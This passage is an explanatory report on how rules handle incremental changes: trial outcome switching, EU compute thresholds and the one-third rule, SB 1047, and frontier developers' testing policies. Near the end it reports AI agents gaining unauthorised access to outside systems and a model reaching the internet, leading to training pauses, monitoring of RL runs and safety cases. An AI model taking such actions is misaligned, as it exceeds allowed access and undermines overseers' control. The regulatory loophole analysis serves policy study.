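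Mott and colleagues cite estimates that carrying out an amendment cost American sponsors $141,000 to $535,000 on average. A threshold based on cost would therefore catch the new hospitals and extra visits but miss the switch to week 24, even if it applied to the total cost of all changes.

Whether a change is acceptable depends on what the researchers knew when they made it. In a blinded trial, the researchers don't know which patients received the drug until they unblind the data at the end. A sponsor that changes the primary outcome before then, perhaps because too few patients are having heart attacks to measure a difference, can't choose the outcome that favours its drug. ICH E6(R3) therefore says that departures from the planned analysis after unblinding should be exceptional, and that sponsors should document and justify them.

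The start of a trial is a safer boundary than unblinding, because doctors can sometimes guess from side effects who got the drug, and in some trials, such as many of surgery, everybody knows. About a quarter of the substantial amendments in the Tufts study came before the first patient's first visit, so they can't have been a response to the trial's own results. The rest could have been, though many surely weren't. The same distinction applies to revising an AI benchmark before or after seeing a model's score.

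### COMPare and the journals

In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues at Oxford (2019) tested whether medical journals catch changed outcomes. They checked all 67 trials that five leading journals published between 19 October and 30 November 2015. For each trial, they found the outcomes specified before it began, using a public protocol or, if there wasn't one, a public registry, and then looked for each outcome in the published paper.

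All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a guideline for reporting trials. CONSORT lets researchers change outcomes after a trial starts if they disclose and explain the change in the paper. The team therefore counted disclosed changes as correct.

The papers correctly reported 76% of the primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also included an average of 5.4 new outcomes per trial without saying that these were new. In 13 trials, at least one primary outcome was missing altogether. The team found undisclosed discrepancies in 58 of the 67 trials and wrote to the journal about each of them:

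| Journal | Trials | Letters sent | Letters published |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 20 | 16, after an average of 150 days |
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5 | 5 online, of which 2 also in print |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 2 | 2 online |

Only the *BMJ* issued a formal correction, to the outcomes of one trial. Editors at the *New England Journal* replied that they had never required authors to comply with CONSORT and had no space for every outcome. The second point is hard to reconcile with the number of outcomes that authors had added. *JAMA* said that the letters contained too little detail, and that inaccurate registry entries were mainly a problem for the people who ran the registries. The team added more detail to its later letters, but *JAMA* published none of those either. *The Lancet* left it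 to the trials' authors to reply.

The *Annals* editors gave the fullest defence. They argued that a planned outcome can turn out to be a poor choice, and that pre-specification was "not an altar at which to worship". They also said they preferred protocols to registries because registry entries were often vague or out of date. None of the five *Annals* trials had a publicly available protocol dating from before the trial began, so readers couldn't check the outcomes against one. In April 2016 the journal began requiring authors to submit protocols for publication, a change it said it had already planned.

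The editors were right that researchers sometimes have good reasons to change an outcome, but the complaint was that the authors hadn't disclosed the changes. A stronger objection is that many of the 58 trials had problems only in their secondary outcomes, and the team didn't assess whether the discrepancies altered any conclusions. The *New England Journal*, which rejected every letter, had reported 27 of its 28 primary outcomes correctly.

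Other research suggests that switching does affect conclusions. Goldacre and colleagues cite a 2015 review that covered eight studies of its effect on statistical significance. Switching favoured significant results in half the trials, and the reviewers thought this was probably an underestimate.

The team also disclosed that it had added two outcomes to its own study after writing the protocol. Readers can therefore discount those outcomes if they look convenient, and the CONSORT guidelines only call for authors to make that possible.

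### Changes visible only in the registry's history

COMPare checked papers against the last version of the outcomes from before the trial began. Researchers can edit the current registry entry at any time, so if they change the registered outcome before publishing, the paper will match the current entry despite the change.

Holst, Haslberger and colleagues (2023), in *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials*, measured how often trials change their primary outcomes. They examined all 1,746 randomised trials completed at German university medical centres between 2009 and 2017 that had published results and an entry in either of two registries. For each trial, they compared the primary outcomes registered at the start, at completion, at publication and in the latest version of the registry entry. In a random sample of 292 trials, they also compared the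 latest version of the entry with the published paper.

They called a change major if it added or dropped a primary outcome, or swapped one with a secondary outcome. Changes of detail, such as a different measurement date, counted as minor. In the random sample:

| Primary outcome changed | Any change | Major change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At any point after the trial began | 55% | 23% |
| Between the latest registry entry and the paper | 41% | 18% |
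| Only within the registry, so that the latest entry matches the paper | 14% | 4% |

Researchers mentioned the change in the paper for only two of the 161 trials that had one. In some trials, they changed outcomes at two or three stages. Even this method would miss an outcome that researchers changed and then restored between two of the four points.

The 55% includes harmless edits, such as adding the name of a scale, so the 23% is a better guide to serious changes. The reviewers often disagreed at first about whether a paper and a registry entry described the same outcome, though they settled these cases by discussion. Any rule that depends on spotting changes of wording could lead to similar disagreements.

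Changes were even more common in a smaller study, *Assessing selective outcome reporting in sleep disorder trials*, in which 26 of 54 trials had made a high-impact change to a primary outcome.

### What dated registration can do

A registry that keeps every dated version makes it hard to deny that an outcome changed. Holst and colleagues could identify the 14% only because the registry had kept the old entries. The dates also show roughly when changes happened. In the full German set, a primary outcome changed in the registry between completion and publication in 9% of trials, and after publication in 8%.

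These dates are suggestive, but they don't show what the researchers had seen. Holst and colleagues didn't know when each trial closed its dataset, which can happen after the recorded completion date. A late edit might be an attempt to hide a switch, or it might record a decision made years earlier, before anyone knew the results. To tell these apart, a registry would also need a dated record of who had access to the results.

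Sponsors don't always keep registry entries up to date. According to the US National Library of Medicine, which runs the registry ClinicalTrials.gov, American rules require an update within 30 days of ethics approval if the sponsor tells participants about the change. Sponsors might never tell participants about a new way of analysing the results, so that deadline might not apply. In the British trials, only 33% of the changes to outcomes that Mott and colleagues found appeared in the registry. Researchers can also point to whichever baseline suits them when a trial has several, and Goldacre and colleagues found one trial with three different sets of outcomes from the same period, two in registries and one in a protocol.

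Registration also doesn't stop anyone from switching outcomes, and it deters them only if somebody checks. The *New England Journal* told the COMPare team that interested readers could compare the documents, but checking each trial took the team one to seven hours. Holst and colleagues suggest that journals employ specialists to read the old versions and that registries flag trials with major changes. Journals are well placed to check because they can refuse to publish until the authors explain any discrepancy.

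## AI law: how much extra training makes a new model

When a company trains an existing AI model further, lawmakers have to decide whether the result is still the same model and who is responsible for it. A clinical trial, by contrast, remains the same trial however often its sponsor amends the protocol. The EU has rules on this for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants. These rules are separate from the "substantial modification" test for high-risk systems.

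The EU doesn't require permission to train a model, but the AI Act gives duties to the model's provider, the company that develops it (or has it developed) and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Providers generally have to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk". The provider must then also notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

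The main text on later training is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

### Further training by the original developer

Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run that builds its general abilities. It includes anything the provider, or others on its behalf, later do to the model, before or after release. The Commission chose this broad definition because developers compress, merge and distil models in ways that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's commentary, gives the same reading, that no amount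 of extra compute makes the original developer's model a new one.

If OpenAI puts the base model of the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra through more RL, for example, the guidelines would treat the result as the same model. A developer's duties last for the model's whole lifecycle, so OpenAI would still have to keep the documentation up to date and, if the model poses systemic risk, assess that risk continuously.

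The compute total also never resets to zero. Before pre-training starts, the developer estimates the model's total compute. If the estimate is below 10^25 FLOP, the developer must keep monitoring the model's actual and expected compute for as long as the model exists. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens (short pieces of text). For large language models of the usual design, the guidelines approximate training compute as

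$$C \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens}$$

which gives 9×10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold. A year later the developer decides to train the model on another 4.5 trillion tokens, an extension of 30%. This adds 2.7×10^24 FLOP and brings the total to 1.17×10^25, so the developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the extension will cross the threshold. Splitting the extension into three equal parts wouldn't help. The first part would bring the total to 9.9×10^24, and the second would take it past the threshold.

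The Commission accepts any estimate of training compute that the provider believes is accurate to within 30%, partly because developers often have to make estimates before training ends. A model reported at 9×10^24 FLOP could have used anything from 6.3×10^24 to 1.17×10^25. The permitted error is as large as the whole extension in the example, so a developer could cross the threshold without knowing it.

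A provider that put a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the Commission says this applies throughout the model's lifecycle. Because the definition of a model is broad, a developer that keeps training a base model from 2024 appears to keep the later deadline, while one that starts a new pre-training run does not.

A provider can try to persuade the Commission that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk. If the Commission agrees, the provider must notify it again when there is a "substantial change" in any of the facts behind the decision. This is the closest the guidelines come to an approval with a change threshold. Comparing the model with the facts in the original decision is sensible because it counts every change since then, but the guidelines do not specify how large a change must be to count as substantial.

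### The one-third rule for other companies

An independent company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats the use of more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indicator of such a change.

A company that crosses this line has to document only its own modification and the data it used. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the company takes on all the duties for such models, including notification.

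The Commission chose a proportion rather than a fixed amount because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute. In the example, a third of the original compute is enough to train the model on 5 trillion extra tokens. If the model had twice as many parameters and the same original data, a third of its original compute would still be enough for 5 trillion extra tokens.

The European Commission cites no measurements to support the one-third threshold. It expects a modification of that size to change a model significantly, and thinks the original provider couldn't reasonably foresee the effect on systemic risk. It also concedes that few modifications may currently be large enough to meet the threshold, and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. Its *General FAQ* still gave the one-third figure in April 2026. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, lists guidelines on this subject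 as published on 18 July 2026. That date may be a mistake, since it is exactly a year after the date on the 2025 text, but it is worth checking for a revision before relying on the figure.

If the company making the change can't find out or estimate how much compute the original model used, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original poses systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP if it doesn't. For the model in the example, a company that knows the original compute can add up to 3×10^24 FLOP before it becomes a provider, but one that can't work it out becomes a provider after 3.3×10^22 FLOP, about 90 times less. Companies therefore have a good reason to ask the original developer for the figure.

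### Three companies in a chain

Suppose three independent companies extend the same model one after another, each by 30%. The total depends on what "the original model" means for the second and third companies. If it means the first developer's model, each company adds 2.7×10^24 FLOP and the total reaches 1.71×10^25. If it means the model that each company received, each addition is larger than the last and the total reaches 1.98×10^25. Under both readings, every company stays below the one-third threshold.

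| Who extends the 9×10^24 FLOP model | Total compute | Likely result under the guidelines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The original developer, by 30% | 1.17×10^25 | It notifies the Commission |
| One other company, by 30% | 1.17×10^25 | It doesn't become a provider |
| One other company, by 40% | 1.26×10^25 | It becomes the provider of a model with presumed systemic risk |
| Three other companies in turn, by 30% each | 1.71×10^25 to 1.98×10^25 | None becomes a provider |

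The guidelines don't add together successive modifications by independent companies, so the one-third test applies to each change separately. They don't specify whether two modifications by the same outside company count as one, so a single company might also be able to stay under the threshold by splitting its work.

The Commission still has some room to act, because the one-third figure is only an indicator and each case needs its own assessment. But the underlying test also concerns the effect of "the modification", and the third company could argue that its contribution was modest. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk whatever its compute. It is unclear who would then have the duties, since the original developer didn't make the changes and none of the others has become a provider.

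It is easier to argue that the companies aren't really independent. If the original developer asks a subsidiary to do the extra training, the subsidiary is presumably acting on the developer's behalf. When customers fine-tune a model through the developer's own service, the Commission considers who controls the weights, and that may be the developer.

The likelihood of such a chain depends partly on cost. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) use an estimate of about $100 million for 10^26 FLOP. At that rate, each 30% step would cost roughly $3 million, which is too much for a hobbyist but affordable for many companies. Those companies would also need the model's weights, so the risk is mainly with models whose weights are published.

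The gap would be fairly easy to close. When a company builds on existing weights, the guidelines already count the compute used to train those weights toward the new model's cumulative total. They would also need to require each company to pass that total on, and to make the company that takes it past 10^25 FLOP responsible for the resulting model.

### What counts as training compute

An annex to the guidelines gives two definitions of the cumulative compute total. To decide whether a model poses systemic risk, the provider should generally count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. For other models, the provider counts only compute that contributes directly to updating the model's parameters.

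The first definition includes the compute used to generate training data with a model, even for data the developer throws away. If a developer generates 100 examples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100. But the developer can leave out the compute behind generated data that is publicly accessible, because such data may be impossible to tell apart from everything else online. Read literally, this exception would let a developer reduce its total by publishing the data.

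Developers can also leave out evaluations, failed experiments, and the training of separate models that serve as graders in RL. The attempts that a model produces in RL aren't mentioned by name, but they clearly contribute to its capabilities, so they should count towards the 10^25 threshold. It is less clear that they contribute "directly" to parameter updates, so a company that modifies a smaller model with RL could argue for leaving them out and staying below the one-third threshold.

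### Updating the Code of Practice's risk reports

Counting FLOP misses changes that use little compute. The EU deals with these through a voluntary code that providers can sign to help show that they comply with the law. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, calls for a full assessment before a signatory releases a model with systemic risk. The signatory explains in a Model Report why it considers the risks acceptable and sends the report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models.

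The company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this explanation. For example, the model's capabilities may have changed materially through further post-training, new tools, or more inference compute (the compute a model uses to answer requests). A serious incident or a better way of testing models can also require an update.

The code works much like a cumulative rule, because with each change a company has to ask whether the explanation in its last report still holds. Suppose a company releases a model, gives it a web browser in March, adds more RL in April, and lets it work longer on each problem in May. Each change might look immaterial on its own, but by May the explanation in the last report concerns a model with no browser, less training and shorter working times. As with changes to medical devices, though, there is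 no common unit for adding up the changes, and the company itself decides when they have become material.

Regardless of that judgement, the code also requires a company to update the report for its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed since the last report, a more capable model is coming within a month, or the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an approved reference. The AI Office should therefore learn of gradual changes to a leading model within six months.

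The company has more discretion during training than at release. If it deliberately changes a model and plans to release the change, it must complete the new assessment and report first. For changes it keeps in-house, it only has to complete them within a reasonable time. It also runs lighter evaluations at trigger points it sets itself, such as an amount of compute or a stage of development.

### "Similarly safe or safer" models

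A model that closely resembles one the company has already assessed gets lighter treatment. The company doesn't have to hire independent evaluators for it, update its report every six months or publish a summary of the report. To qualify for a given risk, the model must meet these conditions:

- the company foresees no materially different way for the risk to arise;
- the model scores no higher than the reference model on suitable benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error, though the company can disregard minor gains that don't materially increase the risk;
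- no known difference in design, tools, tendencies or safeguards is likely to increase the risk materially.

This resembles the American system of clearing medical devices by their similarity to earlier ones, which cleared the hip implant with 95 predecessors. The code largely prevents such long chains of comparisons by requiring that a reference model has itself completed the full assessment with an acceptable result, and that the AI Office has its report.

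Suppose a fully assessed model scores 60 on a benchmark with a margin of error of 0.7 points. A second version scores 60.5 and gets the lighter treatment. A third scores 61, which is within the margin of the second version but not of the first. Because the second version skipped parts of the full assessment, it shouldn't serve as the reference, so the company has to compare the third version with the first. The third version then doesn't qualify for the lighter treatment unless the company can show that the gain is too minor to matter. This reading is slightly open to argument, because the code doesn't explicitly state that a model with exemptions hasn't "completed" the assessment.

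The more important exception allows models already on the market when the chapter came out to serve as references without a full assessment, provided that the company knows them well and has no reasonable grounds to think their risks unacceptable. This is a practical compromise, since these models were already in use, but it means that a new model can get lighter treatment by resembling one that nobody fully assessed. The ceiling on benchmark scores limits this problem, because a model much more capable than its reference can't qualify.

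If a reference model loses its status, perhaps after an incident, the company has six months to find another one or complete the parts of the assessment that it skipped.

### California's vetoed bill

California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that set a fixed amount instead of a proportion, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The bill would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of more than $100 million. It would also have covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3×10^25 FLOP at a cost of more than $10 million. A smaller modification would have produced only a "derivative" of the covered model.

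For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, the fixed amount is 30% of the original compute, close to the EU's threshold of one third. For a model trained with ten times as much compute, it is 3%. A fixed amount therefore becomes stricter, relative to the original compute, as models grow, unless someone updates it. The bill would have let a state agency update it from 2027.

Pistillo and Villalobos noticed that the bill's fine-tuning test applied only if the starting model was already covered. On their reading, a developer could have trained a model with 9×10^25 FLOP, which was below the threshold, and then fine-tuned it with another 9×10^25 without the second stage counting. The EU's cumulative total would include both stages if the original developer did the fine-tuning, as the 30% extension showed.

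An earlier draft of the bill also covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with 10^26 FLOP, but the legislature dropped this test. In his veto message, Newsom described the central question as whether to regulate by cost and computation or by a system's actual risks.

### Four ways to save training compute

A developer can also stay below a threshold by getting more capability from the same training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos examine four techniques. They wrote before the Commission issued its guidelines, so some of the gaps they found have since closed and at least one remains open:

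| Technique | Estimated saving in training compute | Treatment in the EU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning an existing model | Varies by task | All of it counts for the original developer; for others, the one-third test applies |
| Reusing a model as a teacher | Up to about 10 times | The teacher's training doesn't count in distillation |
| Expanding a smaller model | 20% to 76% | Both stages count, with no adjustment for the saving |
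| Using more compute per answer | About 100 times, for 100 to 1,000 times more compute per answer | Doesn't count, but may require a new Model Report |

The second technique includes distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". Pistillo and Villalobos imagine a developer that trains a teacher above the threshold, never releases it, and sells a student that falls below it. They propose either regulating every student of an above-threshold teacher or setting a threshold ten times lower for such models.

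The Commission instead told providers that they needn't count the teacher's training. The student's provider still counts the compute used to generate any non-public training data, but this may be far less than the compute used to train the teacher. The developer might have duties for the teacher itself, since the guidelines treat a model as on the market if a company uses it in internal processes essential to a product. Whether training a student counts as such a process is open to dispute.

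In model expansion, a developer adds untrained parameters to a trained model and continues training. The EU counts the earlier and later compute together, so splitting training into two stages doesn't lower the total. But if expansion halves the compute needed for a given ability, an expanded model trained with 6×10^24 FLOP could match an ordinary one trained with 1.2×10^25. One suggested EU threshold for expanded models is therefore 5×10^24 FLOP, or 2×10^24 to be cautious.

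The fourth technique gives a model more compute per request and needs no further training. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP would normally use about 10^11 FLOP per request. The authors estimate that using 1,000 times more could make it perform like a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, and they would add this equivalent amount to the training total. They acknowledge that the company pays the extra cost on every request, which should limit the method's use in ordinary products. But someone with a few very valuable requests, such as a search for flaws in important software, might still find it worth the money.

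### The 15% proposal

Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set an American reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP but didn't specify whether fine-tuning counted. Pistillo and Villalobos wanted a rule for it. Counting all fine-tuning seemed excessive to them, because it usually takes less than 1% of pre-training compute and often serves to make models safer or easier to use. Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone.

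One proposal would count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute "in one instance or in the aggregate". The threshold is cumulative, so two rounds of 8% would count. Fine-tuning by three companies in turn would also count if it totaled more than 15% and "aggregate" includes work by different companies.

The 15% figure comes from a published study of how a model's loss, its error in predicting text, falls as training compute rises. Under the formula the authors take from it, loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15. Random variation in the results was about 1%, so they wanted a 2% fall before they would be confident that a model had improved. The compute needed for that is

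$$0.98^{-1/0.15} \approx 1.144$$

times the original amount, an increase of 14.4%, which they rounded up. The same formula gives a sense of scale for the EU rule. An increase of a third lowers loss by about 4%, and a chain that multiplies compute by 2.2 lowers it by about 11%.

The threshold is based on the smallest improvement that researchers could detect, which isn't necessarily the smallest one that matters for safety. If more precise experiments could detect a 1% fall, the same method would set the threshold at 7%, even though the models would be no more dangerous.

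The evidence also comes from general pre-training, while fine-tuning usually aims at particular skills. The paper compares three families of fine-tuned models, including Minerva, which was trained on mathematics. Fine-tuning used less than 10% of the original compute in every case, yet some models improved a lot on narrow tasks. The paper also cites a method that greatly improved performance on some tasks with 0.1% to 1% of pre-training compute. A 15% rule would not cover any of these changes, or a similarly small one that taught a model to attack computer systems.

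### Large reinforcement learning runs

The proposal assumes that fine-tuning is a small final step that rarely creates new general abilities. That assumption is harder to defend for large RL runs. OpenAI's decision to hold back its largest RL run over cyber risks suggests that the company thought RL alone could make a model considerably more dangerous.

Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 7×10^25 FLOP and then uses another 3.5×10^25 for RL. The 15% rule counts the RL, so the total of 1.05×10^26 crosses the American threshold, which seems right. But if most developers use RL on this scale, the exemption no longer separates ordinary fine-tuning from disguised retraining, and the rule becomes almost the same as the EU's cumulative total. An RL stage of 10% would still be exempt, although the formula behind the 15% figure gives no reason to think that a smaller RL stage is harmless.

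Heavy RL also weakens the EU's one-third rule, because it increases the original model's training compute. If a model used 2×10^25 FLOP for pre-training and the same amount for RL, an outside company can add up to a third of the total, about 1.3×10^25 FLOP, without becoming a provider. The company could spend all of this on RL in one field, such as finding software flaws, which would be two-thirds as much RL as the original developer did across all fields.

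California's abandoned performance test would have handled this case better than any fixed share of compute, and it would also have covered distillation and expansion without a separate conversion rate for each. But as with capability measures generally, nobody can apply it reliably before the model exists. A compute total can still serve as an initial warning, but the decision to reassess a model after further training also has to depend on tests of what the model can do.

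## AI developers' own rules for reassessing models and approving runs

Before the EU's duties took effect, several AI developers had written rules for retesting their models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, compares the safety policies of twelve companies. Most of the policies define levels of dangerous capability, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon, and the safeguards a model needs once it reaches them. All the policies except those of Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA address how often the company tests its models.

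A developer can't avoid a fixed capability threshold by splitting a large improvement into smaller ones, because the small improvements can add up to the same level. But developers have to test a model to know whether it has reached the threshold, and thorough tests are slow and expensive. Each policy therefore also needs a rule for how much a model can change before the next test, and developers can avoid that rule by splitting a large change into smaller ones.

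### The early compute multiples

The first policies measured change in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. If a new method gets the same performance from half the FLOP, a run that uses it has an effective compute of twice its actual FLOP.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) dates OpenAI's first policy to 18 December 2023. Under that policy, according to the forum post *OpenAI preparedness framework*, OpenAI would test for dangerous capabilities at least every time effective compute doubled. In May 2024, Google DeepMind said it aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning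 progress.

*A brief assessment of OpenAI's preparedness framework* argued for the shorter interval. It cited research in which in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its instructions, appeared and fully developed over a fivefold increase in compute. Another ability might therefore change a model's risks over a threefold increase or less, and a developer that tested after every fourfold increase could miss the whole transition.

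The size of this problem is easy to estimate. Suppose an ability develops while compute grows by a factor *k*, and the developer tests at every increase by a factor *m*. If *k* is at least *m*, at least one test falls during the transition. If *k* is smaller and the transition is equally likely to start anywhere between two tests on a logarithmic scale, the chance is

$$P = \frac{\ln k}{\ln m}$$

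| Early policy | Compute interval | Chance of a test during a threefold transition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, 2023 | 2 times | 100% |
| Anthropic, 2023 | 4 times | 79% |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | 6 times | 61% |

Anthropic tried to make up for its longer interval between tests with a safety buffer. It planned to design tests that would give a warning at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous, so that a fourfold increase between tests would still leave a margin. This works if a dangerous ability shows early signs, but an ability that appears suddenly might not show any.

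In October 2024 Anthropic kept the fourfold compute threshold but replaced the quarterly tests. A model now needed a full assessment if it had used four times the effective compute of the last fully assessed model, or if six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Anthropic counted these improvements in calendar time because it had no good way to measure their effect. Splitting the improvements into smaller batches doesn't avoid the time limit, because the months add up.

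Anthropic applied the rule in August 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4.1 less than three months after Claude Opus 4. The company judged that the new model met neither condition, so it did not have to do a full assessment, though it ran some of the tests anyway.

### What replaced the multiples

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets no compute multiple in its rules on which models to test. OpenAI explains in it that advances in reasoning can unlock new capabilities without as much training as before, which is probably why a compute trigger became less useful. The framework instead covers any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold whose risks an existing safeguards report doesn't address. The examples include:

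- every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release;
- any agent, even one for internal use only, that substantially advances the frontier of capability;
- a significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as publishing its weights, if the existing reports no longer reasonably apply;
- an incremental update with an "unexpectedly significant" increase in capability.

The third example works like a cumulative rule, because OpenAI has to compare the model's current use with what the last reports covered. The last example is weaker, because a company can't know that an update has made a model unexpectedly capable without measuring the model, and the rule is supposed to determine whether to measure it.

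According to a footnote, a model fine-tuned from one below the "High" capability threshold ordinarily needs no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that its capability has risen significantly. Suppose OpenAI tests a model and then fine-tunes it three times, each time starting from the latest version. The first update qualifies for this exemption because OpenAI has tested its parent. The second update's parent is the first update, which may not have had a full test, so OpenAI ought to compare the second update with the original model, although this isn't explicit in the footnote. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of its own senior staff, decides unclear cases.

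OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal duties in the EU and California. Under the framework, OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the risk report on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed since the last one. Small changes add up, because OpenAI compares the model with the version in the last report. This exemption is somewhat broader than the one in the EU's code, which requires that the model hasn't changed. OpenAI could use it for a model that had new tools but the same underlying abilities, though it also promises to update the report if a new integration materially increases risk.

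The same framework requires OpenAI to record the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a model's risks might no longer hold. Such a list could be more useful than a percentage, because an engineer who wants to add a tool could check the change against it beforehand, and a reviewer could see whether several small changes together had met one of the conditions. The framework gives no examples, so it is hard to judge how specific the lists are.

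Other developers have also moved away from compute multiples. When Google DeepMind revised its framework in February 2025, it dropped the sixfold figure and said it would test its strongest models "regularly", along with any that might show an exceptional increase in capability. Anthropic rewrote its policy around periodic risk reports in February 2026. The South Korean internet company Naver kept a multiple for longer. Under its policy, which was still among the twelve that METR compared in December 2025, Naver planned to evaluate its systems every three months, or sooner if their performance increased sixfold.

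Time limits have generally lasted better than compute multiples. A time limit is easy to check and covers every kind of improvement, but if a model improves twice as fast, twice as much change accumulates before the next review.

### The last release or the last assessment

Whether a new model needs a full assessment can depend on which earlier model it is compared with. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's record-setting releases rose from 150.0 for GPT-5 to 161.3 for GPT-5.5 Pro, in steps of at most 3.3 points. If a policy required a full assessment after a rise of 4 points, and the developer compared each model only with the previous release, the models would gain 11.3 points without an assessment.

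If the developer compares each model with the last one it assessed, the policy applies exactly twice, whatever the scores in between. The total rise is less than 4 points before the first assessment, and the next release adds at most 3.3, so the first assessment happens before the total reaches 7.3. More than 4 of the 11.3 points then remain, which is enough for a second assessment. A third would need a total rise of at least 12 points.

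The 4-point trigger is invented, and nobody uses the index to approve models. The index measures general ability, so a model could become much better at designing viruses while its score barely changed. These releases are also separate models rather than stages of one approved training run, and OpenAI's framework covers each as a new frontier model. The comparison is more relevant to updates between major releases, where OpenAI has more freedom to decide that a change is too small to test.

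### The runs OpenAI held back

In 2026 OpenAI also began to restrict the training runs themselves, partly because its AI agents had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The company was also concerned that its next model, Astra, might have reached "Critical", the highest level for cyber capabilities in its framework.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes a two-week pause in RL training on the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI held its largest planned RL run for longer but allowed smaller runs to go ahead during that hold.

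Size was only one of the criteria. OpenAI decided case by case which research jobs could resume, and set requirements based on the model and its capabilities. It required monitoring of all RL training and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier release. For Astra, it required monitoring whenever the model used tools. These rules applied to runs of any length.

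Before the summer, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, mainly large RL runs and the use of frontier models inside the company. It left out some training and tests with tools. OpenAI estimates that the expanded monitoring uses about 20% as much inference compute as the work it monitors. Developers rarely publish figures for the overhead of removing an exemption. This one is fairly high, though having people review every job would be much more expensive.

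OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The new safety and security requirements were in place by then, but OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. A threshold based only on size would have let the small runs go first. OpenAI didn't explain the order, but it may have secured the large run's environment first because that run mattered most to its plans.

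The hold also shows how much discretion a fixed capability level can leave a developer. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a model with Critical cyber capabilities until it had specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August, the company decided that Astra might have reached that level. Eleven days later, some Astra training and tests were running under the strictest controls, while many others remained paused. On 1 September, OpenAI formally classified Astra as Critical and said the safeguards were good enough for release. Whether OpenAI followed its own rule depends on whether the rule applied to a model that only might have reached the Critical level, and on whether the new controls counted as the required safeguards.

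OpenAI's September pause, which began after a model reached the internet, lasted until 1 October, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. According to InfoCom, Anthropic delayed pre-training of new frontier models by six weeks and said it made the decision independently of any security incident.

### Safety cases

During the September pause, OpenAI published guidelines for approving RL runs. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the run's risks are acceptable. Nuclear and aviation companies already use safety cases. OpenAI called a full safety case an aspiration because each new level of AI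 capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

Under the guidelines, a safety case covers how the developer trains the model to behave, how it contains the model and how it monitors it. 卜淑情, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the approval procedure, which OpenAI was introducing internally at the time:

1. The team responsible for the run writes the safety case.
2. Somebody from another team writes a dissent report that looks for weaknesses and gives an independent view of the risk, and the training team has to respond.
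3. Senior leaders review the case. They include the chief scientist, the head of safety and a research head or vice-president, and any one of them can veto the run.
4. If a new problem might invalidate the case, such as a newly discovered security flaw, the company is ready to pause every affected run immediately.

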